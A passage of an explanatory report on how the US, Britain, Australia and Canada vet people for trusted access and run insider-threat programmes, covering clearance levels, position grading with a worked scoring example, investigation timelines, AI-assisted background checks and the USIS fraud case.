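# How governments vet and monitor people with trusted access, and what carries over to AI systems

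## Who counts as an insider, and who guards against them

Governments let large numbers of people handle secrets, weapons, sensitive buildings and computer networks, and any of those people could misuse the access. Personnel vetting is how a government decides whether to trust someone with that access, and whether to keep trusting them. An insider-threat programme is a team and its procedures for monitoring how trusted people use their access and intervening when something looks wrong. In the United States, both cover soldiers, civil servants and the staff of private contractors. More than 100 federal departments and agencies are involved in granting security clearances, the formal findings that a person may see classified information, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office.

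### Insider, insider threat, insider risk

The US national policy of November 2012, included in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource". Resources include people, facilities, information, equipment, networks and systems. The definition depends only on access, so it covers both a cleaner with a building pass and an analyst with a clean thirty-year record.

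The same policy defines insider threat as the threat that such a person will use their access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The harm may be espionage, terrorism, or the loss or degradation of a department's resources, which an honest employee can cause by mistake. The programmes do not cover disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, and Executive Order 13587, the 2011 order behind the policy, forbids the bodies it created from trying to deter or detect them.

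The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises public bodies and critical infrastructure operators, uses a broader definition. Its *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. A retired engineer who remembers how a plant's alarms work would count. Harm to the organisation alone is enough, and it can come from malicious, complacent or unintentional acts. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA revised its longer *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* in September 2026. That guide also covers negligence and unintentional actions, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

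*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) gives the clearest definition of insider risk. Paul Martin once ran the British government's protective-security advice body, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. The paper defines security risk as the amount of harm that is likely to arise if nobody takes further action, and insider risk as the security risk that comes from trusting someone. An organisation chooses to take on this risk when it grants access, and can reduce it by trusting fewer people, giving each person less access, or watching them more closely.

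Martin and Mercer define "insider" more narrowly than the Americans do, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. This excludes an analyst who has done nothing wrong. They still count people who do harm unwittingly, although "betrays" is a poor description of someone who opens a malicious attachment by mistake. The broader American definition is more practical for describing what agencies do, because a vetting officer has to deal with everyone who will get access and cannot know beforehand which few will abuse it.

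### Kinds of insider

Malicious insiders intend to do harm, or at least to profit from it. CISA traces much of this conduct to grievances such as a missed promotion, a withheld bonus or a dismissal. These insiders leak information, sabotage equipment, and harass or attack colleagues. Some steal designs or data in the hope of a better career elsewhere.

Negligent insiders know the rules and ignore them. They let a stranger follow them through a secure door, misplace a storage device, or put off installing a security patch for weeks. CISA distinguishes them from people who make honest mistakes, such as sending a confidential document to a mistyped address.

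CISA also counts opening an infected attachment in a phishing email as an honest mistake, but the employee who does this is better described as deceived. Unlike a typing error, phishing involves an adversary who studies how careful people behave and will try again with a more convincing email, so general advice to take care is a weak defence.

The coerced insider fits CISA's scheme badly. A clerk who copies files because a foreign intelligence service has threatened his family knows what he is doing, but he isn't acting for gain or out of grievance, the two motives by which CISA defines an intentional threat. The nearest category is the "collusive" threat, an insider who works with an outsider, but that suggests the clerk is willing. The prospect of punishment may deter a thief, but it gives the clerk a reason to hide the coercion from the one office that could help him.

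Labels of this kind put each person in a single box. Martin and Mercer instead place human insiders along five dimensions, which they take from an analysis of known cases:

- Intentionality is the extent to which the person acts deliberately, knowing the act to be illicit and potentially harmful.
- External influence is the extent to which an outside party, such as a hostile state, manipulates, directs or coerces the person, as opposed to the person acting on their own initiative.
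- Covertness is the extent to which the person conceals the actions.
- Timing is the point at which the person first became inclined to do harm: before joining the organisation, or after.
- Access is how much the person can legitimately reach, and so how much damage they could do without obtaining more. Insiders typically do obtain more.

The deceived employee and the coerced clerk both score high on external influence, but only the clerk scores high on intentionality. Martin and Mercer concede that the dimensions overlap, since covertness implies some deception and deception implies some intent.

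Martin and Mercer's finding on timing matters most for how a government spends its effort. Most known insiders turned after they had joined, and deliberate infiltration is less common. This evidence covers only people who were caught, and Martin and Mercer acknowledge that the best covert insiders may never be found. A trained infiltrator is presumably better at staying hidden than a disgruntled clerk, so the true share of infiltrators could be higher than the case files suggest. Even so, vetting applicants cannot detect intentions they form only after joining.

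### Deciding whom to trust, and watching how they use it

This is the main reason for having two systems. Vetting produces a decision about a person. The US government's page *Trusted Workforce 2.0* describes it as evaluating whether people are trustworthy enough to do the work of a particular position, with more searching checks for riskier positions. The insider-threat programme looks at conduct. Under the 2012 standards, it aims to deter cleared employees from becoming threats, detect those who pose a risk to classified information, and mitigate that risk.

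Suppose an analyst applies for a sensitive post. Investigators look into her past, an official weighs what they find, and she gets her clearance. Three years later she begins copying files that have nothing to do with her work. Court records and credit reports won't show this, but the insider-threat programme, whose job is to read the network's logs, might notice it.

The two systems share information. Under the national policy, insider-threat staff can review an employee's background investigation, foreign-travel reports and financial disclosures alongside unusual activity on the network. The boundary between the systems has also become less sharp since the United States began replacing reinvestigations done years apart with continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks on people who already hold clearances. Vetting now involves ongoing monitoring too, but mostly through records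 of people's lives outside the office, such as arrests and debts.

Martin and Mercer similarly sort protective measures by when they apply. Pre-trust measures come before the decision to trust someone and include verifying identity, checking for a criminal record, and confirming the education and work history on the application. In-trust measures begin once the person has access and include monitoring, confidential channels for reporting worries about a colleague, and "aftercare", the British term for continuing support and supervision of people who have passed vetting. Both rest on what they call foundations, chiefly governance and culture. For instance, a reporting channel achieves little if staff expect to suffer for using it.

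The scheme does not line up neatly with the American institutions, because continuous vetting is an in-trust measure but belongs to the vetting system. The scheme is useful mainly for showing where a government has put its effort. Martin and Mercer write that many of the field's established practices have only a limited basis in empirical evidence.

### How the American system grew

American vetting rests on a series of executive orders, presidential directives that bind the executive branch. Executive Order 10450, which President Eisenhower signed in April 1953, made each agency head responsible for ensuring that each civilian's employment was "clearly consistent" with national security. It tied the depth of the investigation to the harm a person could do in the post, a principle still in force. It also listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for concern, and for decades agencies used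 that clause to drive out gay and lesbian employees.

Executive Order 12968, of August 1995, set government-wide rules on who is eligible for access to classified information and created a uniform personnel security programme for employees seeking or keeping that access. Executive Order 13467, of June 2008, established the Performance Accountability Council, an interagency body that answers to the president for vetting reform. GAO notes that the order, as later amended, also spells out the duties of the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets clearance policy and oversees how agencies apply it.

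All three orders were mainly about whom to trust. Chelsea Manning's case turned attention to what people do once they are trusted. Manning was a US Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad, with a valid clearance and an account on a classified network that soldiers and diplomats shared. In early 2010 she copied more than 700,000 documents, including battlefield reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and about 250,000 diplomatic cables, and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. Her supervisors knew of angry outbursts but left her access in place for months. No monitoring system caught her. She told a hacker she had met online what she had done, he told the authorities, and the Army arrested her in May 2010. In 2013 a court-martial convicted her of offences including violations of the Espionage Act, acquitted her of aiding the enemy, and sentenced her to 35 years.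 President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

On Martin and Mercer's dimensions, Manning acted deliberately, largely on her own initiative, and in secret from her unit. She first leaked material more than two years after she enlisted. Access stands out among these dimensions because she could open an enormous amount of material she didn't need for her job, on a network built to make sharing easy.

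In October 2011, after a review prompted by the WikiLeaks disclosures, Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which was meant to preserve the sharing of classified information while making it safer. It required every agency that operates or uses classified networks to set up an insider-threat programme, and it created an interagency task force to write common standards. The national policy followed in November 2012 and gave agencies 180 days to establish their programmes, with minimum standards that included monitoring users on classified networks.

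Vetting had slowed badly by January 2018, when GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk government activities. GAO cited delays, a lack of ways to measure the quality of investigations, and trouble with computer systems. That March, the leaders of the Performance Accountability Council began Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of the whole vetting process. Its first phase focused on a backlog of background investigations and reduced it, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). The reform also includes the move to continuous vetting.

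### Who does what now

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 describes the roles of the four officials who lead the Council. The chair comes from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, sets vetting policy for national-security posts. The director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the civil service's central human-resources agency, sets it for everyone else. An under secretary at the Department of Defense, which official documents have called the Department of War since September 2025, oversees the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA).

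The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 per cent of federal background investigations, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It took over the investigations bureau of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in 2019, a transfer described in HSToday's *DoD in Charge of Federal Background Investigations Now as OPM Transfer Completed*. About two dozen other agencies, including several intelligence agencies, also conduct investigations. Most agencies make the final decision about their own employees.

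Each government department runs its own insider-threat programme. The National Insider Threat Task Force writes the standards, helps departments meet them and assesses the results. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly lead the task force, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) Mission*. The center is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies.

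ODNI has been shrinking, but its National Counterintelligence and Security Center has survived. Government Executive's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) described a reorganisation plan that would have cut the center back or closed it. In July 2026 the acting intelligence chief, Bill Pulte, announced a 30 per cent reduction in ODNI's staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). In September 2026 the center had a director and still described itself as leading the executive branch's work on vetting and coordinating its efforts on insider risk.

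ODNI therefore has the same formal duties but fewer people to carry them out, and its oversight was already weak before the latest cuts. GAO checked 305 statistics that ODNI was using to oversee clearances in 2024 and found 191 inaccurate or incomplete. The sample covered seven agencies and does not represent the whole government, but those seven report on more than 90 per cent of people with clearances.

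Britain, Australia and Canada divide the same jobs differently.

| | Britain | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets vetting policy | Cabinet Office | Department of Home Affairs | Treasury Board Secretariat |
| Investigates | UK Security Vetting, for most departments | Australian Government Security Vetting Agency; the security service, ASIO, for the highest clearance | Employing departments, with security assessments from the intelligence service, CSIS |
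| Decides | UK Security Vetting, in most cases | The body that investigated | The head of the employing department |
| Advises on insiders | National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5 | ASIO and Home Affairs | Public Safety Canada |

Canada is closest to the American arrangement in that the employer makes the decision. Australia has moved furthest from that arrangement, as its security service both investigates the people who will see the most sensitive material and makes the decision about them.

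## Grading posts, secrets and clearances

Before investigating an applicant, an agency has to grade the job by how much harm its holder could do. US officials call this position designation. Because the grade is based on the job, an agency can set it before anyone applies. The grade determines how thoroughly investigators will examine whoever gets the job. Much of the grade depends on which secrets the job involves.

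### How the United States grades secrets

American officials classify information at one of three levels, according to the harm they could reasonably expect from its unauthorised disclosure. The tests appear in *Position Designation of National Security and Public Trust Positions* (2010), a federal grading manual. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could cause "damage" to national security, Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Executive Order 13526, the classification order that President Obama signed in December 2009, uses the same words. The official who classifies a document must be able to describe the expected damage, but whether that damage is serious or exceptionally grave is a matter of judgement.

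Some information needs tighter control than its classification level provides. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that could expose how an agency obtained it, such as a summary of an intercepted call that would reveal which telephone the agency was tapping. Agencies divide this material into compartments and admit people to each one separately. Special access programmes (SAPs) apply similar restrictions to particular projects, often weapons or military operations. Both add restrictions to material that already has a level, although people sometimes describe them as ranks above Top Secret. Someone with a Top Secret clearance cannot see the material until the agency admits them to the compartment or programme.

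Nuclear-weapons work has clearances of its own. "Q" access corresponds roughly to Top Secret, and "L" access to Secret.

### Grading a post by the damage it makes possible

Classification levels measure only the harm from disclosure. A customs officer who lets a container through without inspecting it can do great harm without revealing anything, so position designation, the grading of posts, covers every kind of misuse, including neglect. Agencies assess each post twice, once for national security and once for the public's trust in government.

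The national-security grade is called sensitivity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of National Security Positions* (2015) sets three levels:

- Noncritical-sensitive posts could cause significant or serious damage to national security. They include every post that requires eligibility for Confidential, Secret or "L" information.
- Critical-sensitive posts could cause exceptionally grave damage. They include every post that requires eligibility for Top Secret or "Q" information.
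- Special-sensitive posts could cause "inestimable" damage, which OPM's *Position Designation Tool* defines as harm "too severe to be computed or measured". They include posts that require SCI or work on Top Secret SAPs, and any others that the agency head thinks belong there.

A post can be critical-sensitive even if its holder never sees a classified document. The regulation's examples include people who could misuse dangerous pathogens while acting alone, people who maintain critical infrastructure and could sabotage it undetected, and officials who control more than $50 million, if misusing the money could do exceptionally grave damage. Officials who grant clearances are also included, presumably because a corrupt one could clear a spy.

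In an emergency, an agency may appoint someone to a noncritical-sensitive or critical-sensitive post before finishing the usual investigation, but never to a special-sensitive post. If an agency raises a post's grade and the new grade requires a deeper investigation, it has 14 working days to start one. It must also decide whether the current holder can keep doing sensitive work in the meantime.

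The public-trust grade, called risk, is low, moderate or high. It reflects how much a dishonest or careless person in the post could damage the "efficiency or integrity of the service", for instance by diverting benefit payments. Moderate- and high-risk posts are called public trust positions, according to OPM's training slides, *Position Designation Overview* (2023). A critical- or special-sensitive post is automatically high risk, and a noncritical-sensitive post is at least moderate risk.

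OPM's definitions of risk are hard to apply. Its glossary describes a moderate impact as "a fair amount of harm or serious damage" to the public's trust, and a severe impact as "a substantial degree of harm or serious damage". Since "serious damage" appears in both, graders often can't settle a case from the wording alone. OPM tells them to compare the post with lists of example duties instead. Graders are not always specialists. At the Department of Commerce, according to its page *Position Sensitivity*, the hiring manager fills in the online grading tool and the human-resources office validates the result.

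### From five tiers of investigation to three

Sensitivity and risk together determine the tier of background investigation. The government is replacing five tiers with three. *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a government fact sheet, shows how the old and new tiers match up, as follows.

| Post | Old tier | New tier |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive, low risk | 1 | Low |
| Non-sensitive, moderate risk | 2 | Moderate |
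| Noncritical-sensitive, moderate risk (Confidential, Secret, "L") | 3 | Moderate |
| Non-sensitive, high risk | 4 | High |
| Critical- or special-sensitive, high risk (Top Secret, SCI, "Q", most SAPs) | 5 | High |

Fewer tiers should make it easier for vetted staff to move between agencies. Under the old scheme, someone in a moderate-risk post with no access to secrets who took a job requiring a Secret clearance went from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Both posts are now in the moderate tier. But the new scale is coarser, and puts an official in a high-risk post who handles no secrets in the same tier as an intelligence analyst with SCI access.

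The change has taken years. In May 2025, GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) described it as only partly implemented and traced much of the delay to the National Background Investigation Services, a computer system that the Department of Defense is building to support every stage of vetting. In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, according to the Performance Accountability Council. A second investigating agency had switched by the end of June, and the rest are due to follow by September 2027. The speed of the change depends mostly on DCSA, which does nearly all the investigating. Both sets of tiers will be in use until the change is complete.

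### A worked example

Consider a database administrator who looks after personnel records on one agency's Secret network. She maintains the software and can read or change any record. Her supervisor, who knows databases, checks her work from time to time.

The grading has four steps. The point values below come from *Position Designation of National Security and Public Trust Positions*, which OPM has since replaced, so the current values may differ. The National Background Investigation Services' *Position Designation Tool (PDT) User Guide* (2020) still has the same four steps, including one that adjusts the points for scope and supervision.

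1. The first step is national security. She needs a Secret clearance, so her post is at least noncritical-sensitive. If tampering with the database could do exceptionally grave damage, for example by shutting down an essential government operation, the post would be critical-sensitive and go straight to the top tier. A personnel database probably doesn't meet that test.
2. The second step is public trust. The grader goes through a list of duties and marks the damage that misconduct in each could do. A severe impact scores 50 points, a moderate one 15 and a limited one 1. Major responsibility for maintaining a computer system counts as severe, so it scores 50. Suppose that disclosing the personal records would do moderate damage, which adds 15. Her total is 65.
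3. The third step adjusts the total for scope and supervision. At this score, the grader subtracts 15 points because her work affects only one agency, and 5 because a supervisor periodically reviews it. That leaves 45.
4. The last step turns the score into a grade. A score of 50 or more means high risk, 16 to 49 means moderate, and 15 or less means low.

With 45 points, her post is noncritical-sensitive and moderate risk. That puts it in Tier 3 of the old scheme and the moderate tier of the new one.

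Small changes could alter this result. Suppose her supervisor retires and his replacement knows nothing about databases. OPM's glossary treats occasional review by a superior without technical expertise as "limited or no supervision", for which the manual subtracts nothing. Her score would rise to 50 and the post would become high risk, although her powers over the data hadn't changed. The post would also become high risk if, instead, the database began serving several agencies, because the deduction for scope would shrink from 15 points to 5 and leave her with 55.

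Supervision should count, since a well-supervised employee has less opportunity to do harm, but the manual counts it twice. Computer work "under technical review of a higher authority" already scores 15 points in the second step instead of 50, and the third step can then deduct more points for the same review. Periodic review may also be weaker protection than the deduction implies. By OPM's description, a supervisor who reviews work periodically usually judges whether the finished work is sound and doesn't examine the methods in detail. That supervisor could miss an administrator who keeps a database running well while copying everything in it.

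### Levels in Britain, Australia and Canada

The other three countries also match the depth of vetting to the access a post gives. These were their main levels as of 2025.

| Country and level | What it permits | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain:** Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL material and occasional SECRET | Identity, right to work, recent employment, unspent convictions |
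| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Work close to people, places or information that terrorists might target | Adds full criminal records and Security Service (MI5) records |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | Adds credit and financial records |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET | Adds a long interview, referees and a detailed review of finances |
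| **Australia:** Baseline | Up to PROTECTED, the level below SECRET | Identity, police and financial records, referees |
| Negative Vetting 1 | Up to SECRET | Adds a longer history and a security assessment by ASIO |
| Negative Vetting 2 | Up to TOP SECRET | Adds an interview and closer financial scrutiny |
| TOP SECRET-Privileged Access, which is replacing Positive Vetting | The most sensitive TOP SECRET material | Adds a psychological assessment and a much fuller life history |
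| **Canada:** Reliability status | Protected information, which is sensitive but not classified | Identity, employment, credit and criminal record |
| Secret | Confidential and Secret | Adds a security assessment by CSIS |
| Top Secret | Top Secret | A more searching version of the same |
| Enhanced screening | Certain security and intelligence posts | May add a polygraph test |

BPSS is a pre-employment check rather than a formal clearance, but the other British levels build on it. Britain also has an Accreditation Check, used mainly for airport passes, and enhanced versions of SC and DV for some especially sensitive posts. CTC concerns physical access more than secrets. Someone who cleans a minister's office may need one even if they never open a classified file.

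The names of the classification levels differ between countries. Britain stopped using Confidential in 2014 and Australia dropped it in 2018, while Canada and the United States still have it. The United States also gives more attention to posts that involve no secrets. In the other three countries, the higher clearances mostly depend on how the material is classified.

### Being eligible and having access

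A clearance is an official decision that a person is eligible to see secrets. To see a particular document, a cleared person also needs access, which depends on whether their work requires it. Agencies sometimes clear someone but give them no access until a task requires it, which limits how many people can read any given secret.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* describes two groups of people who were eligible for access to classified information but did not have it. Some had not yet needed it, and others no longer needed it but still held sensitive posts. These people present a smaller immediate risk than colleagues who open classified files every day, though an agency can give them access quickly.

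The number of people across the US government eligible for access to classified information peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to about 4.25 million in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016). The total fell by more than 635,000 in 2014, but most of the people removed had no access anyway, as Aftergood (2015) noted. The number with access fell by 164,000.

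In fiscal 2019, 4.2 million people across the US government held security clearances, 1.3 million of them Top Secret. That was still the latest official count in August 2022, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022).

Newer figures cover only the Department of Defense. A 2026 analysis by ClearanceJobs put the department's number of people eligible for access at about 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, up from 4.6 million in fiscal 2021. Between 2.2 and 2.4 million had access, a range that had barely changed in several years. More than 3 million were eligible but did not have access.

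The department's count of cleared people includes those who have left but whose eligibility has not yet lapsed, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The department therefore does not necessarily have more cleared people now than the whole government had in 2019. The count also leaves out four of the department's intelligence agencies, among them the National Security Agency (NSA). The Council attributes the recent growth to a surge in military and federal law-enforcement hiring.

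Any of these totals could be far off. GAO audited ODNI's data for 2024, including the number of cleared people in an agency, and most of the inaccurate figures it found were wrong by 50 per cent or more. The number of people in access is more useful for judging present exposure, because it leaves out the millions who have a clearance but no current access to classified information.

### Grading too high and too low

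Knouff (2026), OPM's suitability director, warned agencies in the memorandum *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* that grading a post too low leaves its holder insufficiently vetted, while grading it too high wastes money and investigators' time.

Over-grading also causes delay. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, initial investigations took an average of 57 days for moderate-risk posts and 82 days for high-risk ones, so a manager who marks a moderate post as high can expect to wait about 25 days longer. Other people's cases take longer too, because the unnecessary work takes up investigators' time. The Performance Accountability Council lists requests to upgrade posts among the reasons DCSA's caseload grew in 2026. The new hire also has to answer more intrusive questions than the job warrants.

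These costs are easy to see, but the harm from under-grading may not appear for years, if ever. A hiring manager with a vacancy has a reason to prefer the quicker investigation, and the software doesn't correct for this. If the manager ticks no national-security duties on the first screen, the tool treats the post as having none. It handles public-trust duties the same way, so forgetting to tick a box can lower a grade but not raise it. OPM listed "Why am I getting the wrong designation?" among the common questions in its 2023 training.

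System administrator is the standard example of a post graded too low. Administrators' job titles can sound routine and their pay may be modest, but they often have wider access than the executives whose accounts they manage. In April 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, announced that it had found some of its information-technology (IT) posts graded as low risk, even though their holders had direct access to systems containing research data, budgets and workforce records. NIH set a minimum of Tier 2 for all IT posts, according to its *NED Updates Intermittent Designations and Investigation Tiers for All IT-Related Positions* (2026).

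The scoring in the 2010 manual can produce such a grade. Suppose the database administrator moves to an unclassified network, where a senior engineer closely supervises her. The grader marks both of her duties as moderate, for a total of 30 points. Working for a single agency takes off 10, and close supervision takes off another 10. That leaves 10 points, which makes the post low-risk. On the Secret network, her clearance would have kept the post at moderate risk whatever the score, but no such minimum applies on an unclassified network.

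To correct the mistake, NIH must pay $455 for each Tier 2 or 3 investigation, compared with $197 for Tier 1. It is applying the new minimum to new posts first. For existing staff, the change takes effect when their badge comes up for renewal or someone updates their record, even just to change a telephone number. This spreads the work over several years. NIH plans to prioritize its most sensitive posts, and other administrators will keep their access with only the lighter check until their turn comes.

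In the best-known case of an administrator abusing his access, the post already had the highest grade. Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the NSA, had a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI when he gave journalists a huge collection of the agency's documents in 2013. An analyst who can read a few compartments gets the same grade as an administrator who can copy the servers that hold them, and there is no deeper tier of investigation for the administrator.

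## Investigating an applicant

After grading a post and choosing someone to fill it, an agency makes a job offer that depends on vetting. Applicants cannot start the process themselves, and anyone who needs a clearance needs an agency to sponsor them. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a 2026 guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research institute RAND, describes the next steps. The applicant completes a questionnaire, and the agency runs a first set of record checks. An investigator then looks into the applicant's past and compiles a file for the official who will decide.

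### The questionnaire

Applicants for national-security posts fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), usually online. They list their homes, jobs and education for roughly the past ten years, along with relatives, foreign travel and contacts, arrests, debts and drug use. The investigator uses these answers to find people to interview, such as neighbours and supervisors, so an applicant who leaves out a job also hides the people who could say what happened there. Omissions and false answers can lead to a refusal, and a deliberate lie on the form is a federal crime.

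The SF-86 is one of three forms that the government has used for more than 30 years. A single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, with simpler questions, is due to replace all three by September 2027. DCSA began using it in April 2026 for the updates that vetted staff file every five years, and collected just over 300 in the first three months, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Later versions will fill in some answers from earlier investigations, which will save applicants time but could also copy old mistakes into new files.

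DCSA sends back 2.9 per cent of submissions because of problems such as missing fingerprints, incomplete answers or a request for the wrong level of investigation. Fixing a returned submission takes 12.5 days on average.

### What records and interviews can show

Fingerprints link an applicant to any criminal record, including one under another name. They cannot confirm the identity of someone whose prints no authority has taken. Police and court records show arrests and convictions but not crimes that went unreported or unsolved.

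A credit report shows loans, missed payments and bankruptcies, which matter because a person in debt may be easier to bribe. It leaves out cash, money owed to friends and most foreign accounts. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Because he had no mortgage, the purchase would have left little trace on a credit report.

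Employers and universities can confirm dates, job titles and degrees. Many employers will say little more because they fear a lawsuit, so a recorded resignation may actually have been a dismissal. Former colleagues and neighbours can describe heavy drinking or a violent temper that no database contains. But applicants choose their referees, and friends tend to be loyal, so investigators also look for people the applicant didn't list.

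A Top Secret investigation normally includes an interview with the applicant, while a Secret one may rely on records unless a problem turns up. The interview is the best chance to clear up gaps and contradictions. For example, the applicant might explain that six months abroad were due to a parent's illness. Interviews are much less useful against someone who has prepared a consistent false story. Some intelligence and law-enforcement posts also require medical, psychological or polygraph tests, which make the process much longer.

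Foreign contacts are the hardest part to check. Officials want to know about relatives, friends and business partners abroad because a foreign government could use them to put pressure on the applicant. Travel records can show that she went to Istanbul, but not whom she met there, and American investigators can't easily question people in another country. They therefore rely on the applicant's own account for much of this part of the file.

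The investigator puts the results into a report of investigation. A separate official, the adjudicator, then weighs it.

### Starting work before the result

The Performance Accountability Council estimates, from incomplete agency data, that about 80 per cent of workers undergoing vetting can start before that decision. They start on a preliminary determination, a temporary decision based on a clean questionnaire, a fingerprint check and searches of the databases most likely to reveal a problem. An applicant for a clearance may get an interim clearance in the same way. From April to June 2026, preliminary determinations took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk posts and 24 days for high-risk ones.

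The investigator may not have interviewed anyone by then. If a former colleague has a serious concern, the agency may learn about it only after the new employee has spent weeks on its network. The agency can withdraw a preliminary determination at any time, but it can't recover what the person has already read or copied.

OPM wants agencies to use these early decisions more, and in March 2026 Knouff told them not to withhold preliminary determinations because of "internal preferences". In a GAO survey, an estimated 45 per cent of contractors said the current reforms had shortened the wait for a preliminary determination. About half of the 45 agencies surveyed said the reforms as a whole had improved their ability to manage risk when taking people on, and 9 per cent said their ability had got worse. These answers are opinions, and GAO did not measure how many people who started work early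 later proved untrustworthy.

Airport workers come under separate rules, but their case shows the risk of granting access before background checks are complete. According to Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, auditors found that the Transportation Security Administration had failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite security notices that should have disqualified them.

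### Moving between agencies

Someone who has already passed vetting shouldn't have to repeat it to do similar work elsewhere. Under a "transfer of trust", a new employer accepts the earlier result if the new post is at the same level or lower. OPM wants agencies to finish qualifying cases in three days. Within the Department of Defense, DCSA takes about two days.

GAO reported in January 2024 that ODNI lacked reliable data on how often agencies across the government honoured each other's clearances. Agencies have reasons to hesitate before accepting a clearance from elsewhere. Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a risk that another will not, and some require a polygraph that the previous employer never gave. Any mistake in the original investigation also carries over, so the new agency has some reason to check again.

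### How long an investigation takes

Since 2004 the government has usually reported the average time for the fastest 90 per cent of cases. In 2026 it began to report the average for all of them as well. The Performance Accountability Council gives these figures, in days, for initial investigations:

| Quarter | High risk, fastest 90% | High risk, all cases | Moderate risk, fastest 90% | Moderate risk, all cases |
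|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, Q4 | 157 | – | 68 | – |
| Fiscal 2026, Q1 | 108 | – | 59 | – |
| Fiscal 2026, Q2 | 90 | 108 | 51 | 61 |
| Fiscal 2026, Q3 | 67 | 82 | 49 | 57 |

The older measure leaves out some very long waits. If both averages for the third quarter cover the same cases, the slowest tenth of high-risk investigations took about 217 days on average, since 0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 217 = 82. These probably include many investigations of people whose foreign ties, debts or scattered work histories need the most checking. The Council's supplementary metrics give lower figures of 60 and 40 days for high- and moderate-risk investigations, apparently on the older measure.

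These figures cover only the investigation, and applicants also wait through the steps before and after it. In the second quarter, the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk national-security cases took an average of 148 days from the first request for information to the final decision, against a target of 75. The fastest 90 per cent of moderate-risk cases averaged 85 days, against a target of 40.

Contractors wait even longer. In September 2026 ClearanceJobs reported averages of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one, counting all cases. The investigation took 97 days for Top Secret and 59 for Secret, and adjudication took longer than the investigation for both. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave lower figures for the first quarter, 227 and 156 days, but left out the slowest tenth of cases. The change of method may explain some or all of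 the increase.

Long waits leave posts empty. In September 2026, CISA had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance while it was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Investigations may also slow again. DCSA's pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter, partly because continuous vetting of existing staff produced more alerts for investigators to follow up.

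### Using AI to shorten the checks

DCSA hopes that AI will save time. Mark Nehmer, an analytics and innovation chief at the agency, described the aim as having AI make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. Under his plan, the software assembles a package of evidence and an analyst reviews and approves it, according to Developments Today's *Pentagon clearance agency outlines a narrower but important AI role*.

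The "months to hours" claim applies to only parts of the review. Software can compare a questionnaire with thousands of records in minutes, but an investigator still has to find a former neighbour and persuade her to talk. The analyst's approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it is easier to check what is in a well-organised package than to notice what the software left out.

A service called eVetting decides simple cases without a manual review, and in fiscal 2025 it produced 102,100 favourable decisions for 34 agencies, according to Knouff. By the third quarter of fiscal 2026, 39 agencies were using it. Officials still decide the harder cases, so a mistake by eVetting is more likely to let an unsuitable person through than to turn a suitable one away.

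### When the work is not done

Pressure for speed had already caused problems when people did all the work. Until 2014 a private company, US Investigations Services (USIS), carried out many background investigations for OPM. A USIS executive, Blake Percival, sued as a whistleblower, and the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014) then accused the company of fraud.

A case could contain several reports, because an applicant who had lived in several places might have an investigator in each. Under the contract, a USIS reviewer had to check every report and send back any that needed more work. Once staff had marked the last report "Review Complete", OPM's computer system released the case automatically and OPM owed USIS most of its fee, which ranged from $95 to $2,500 a case.

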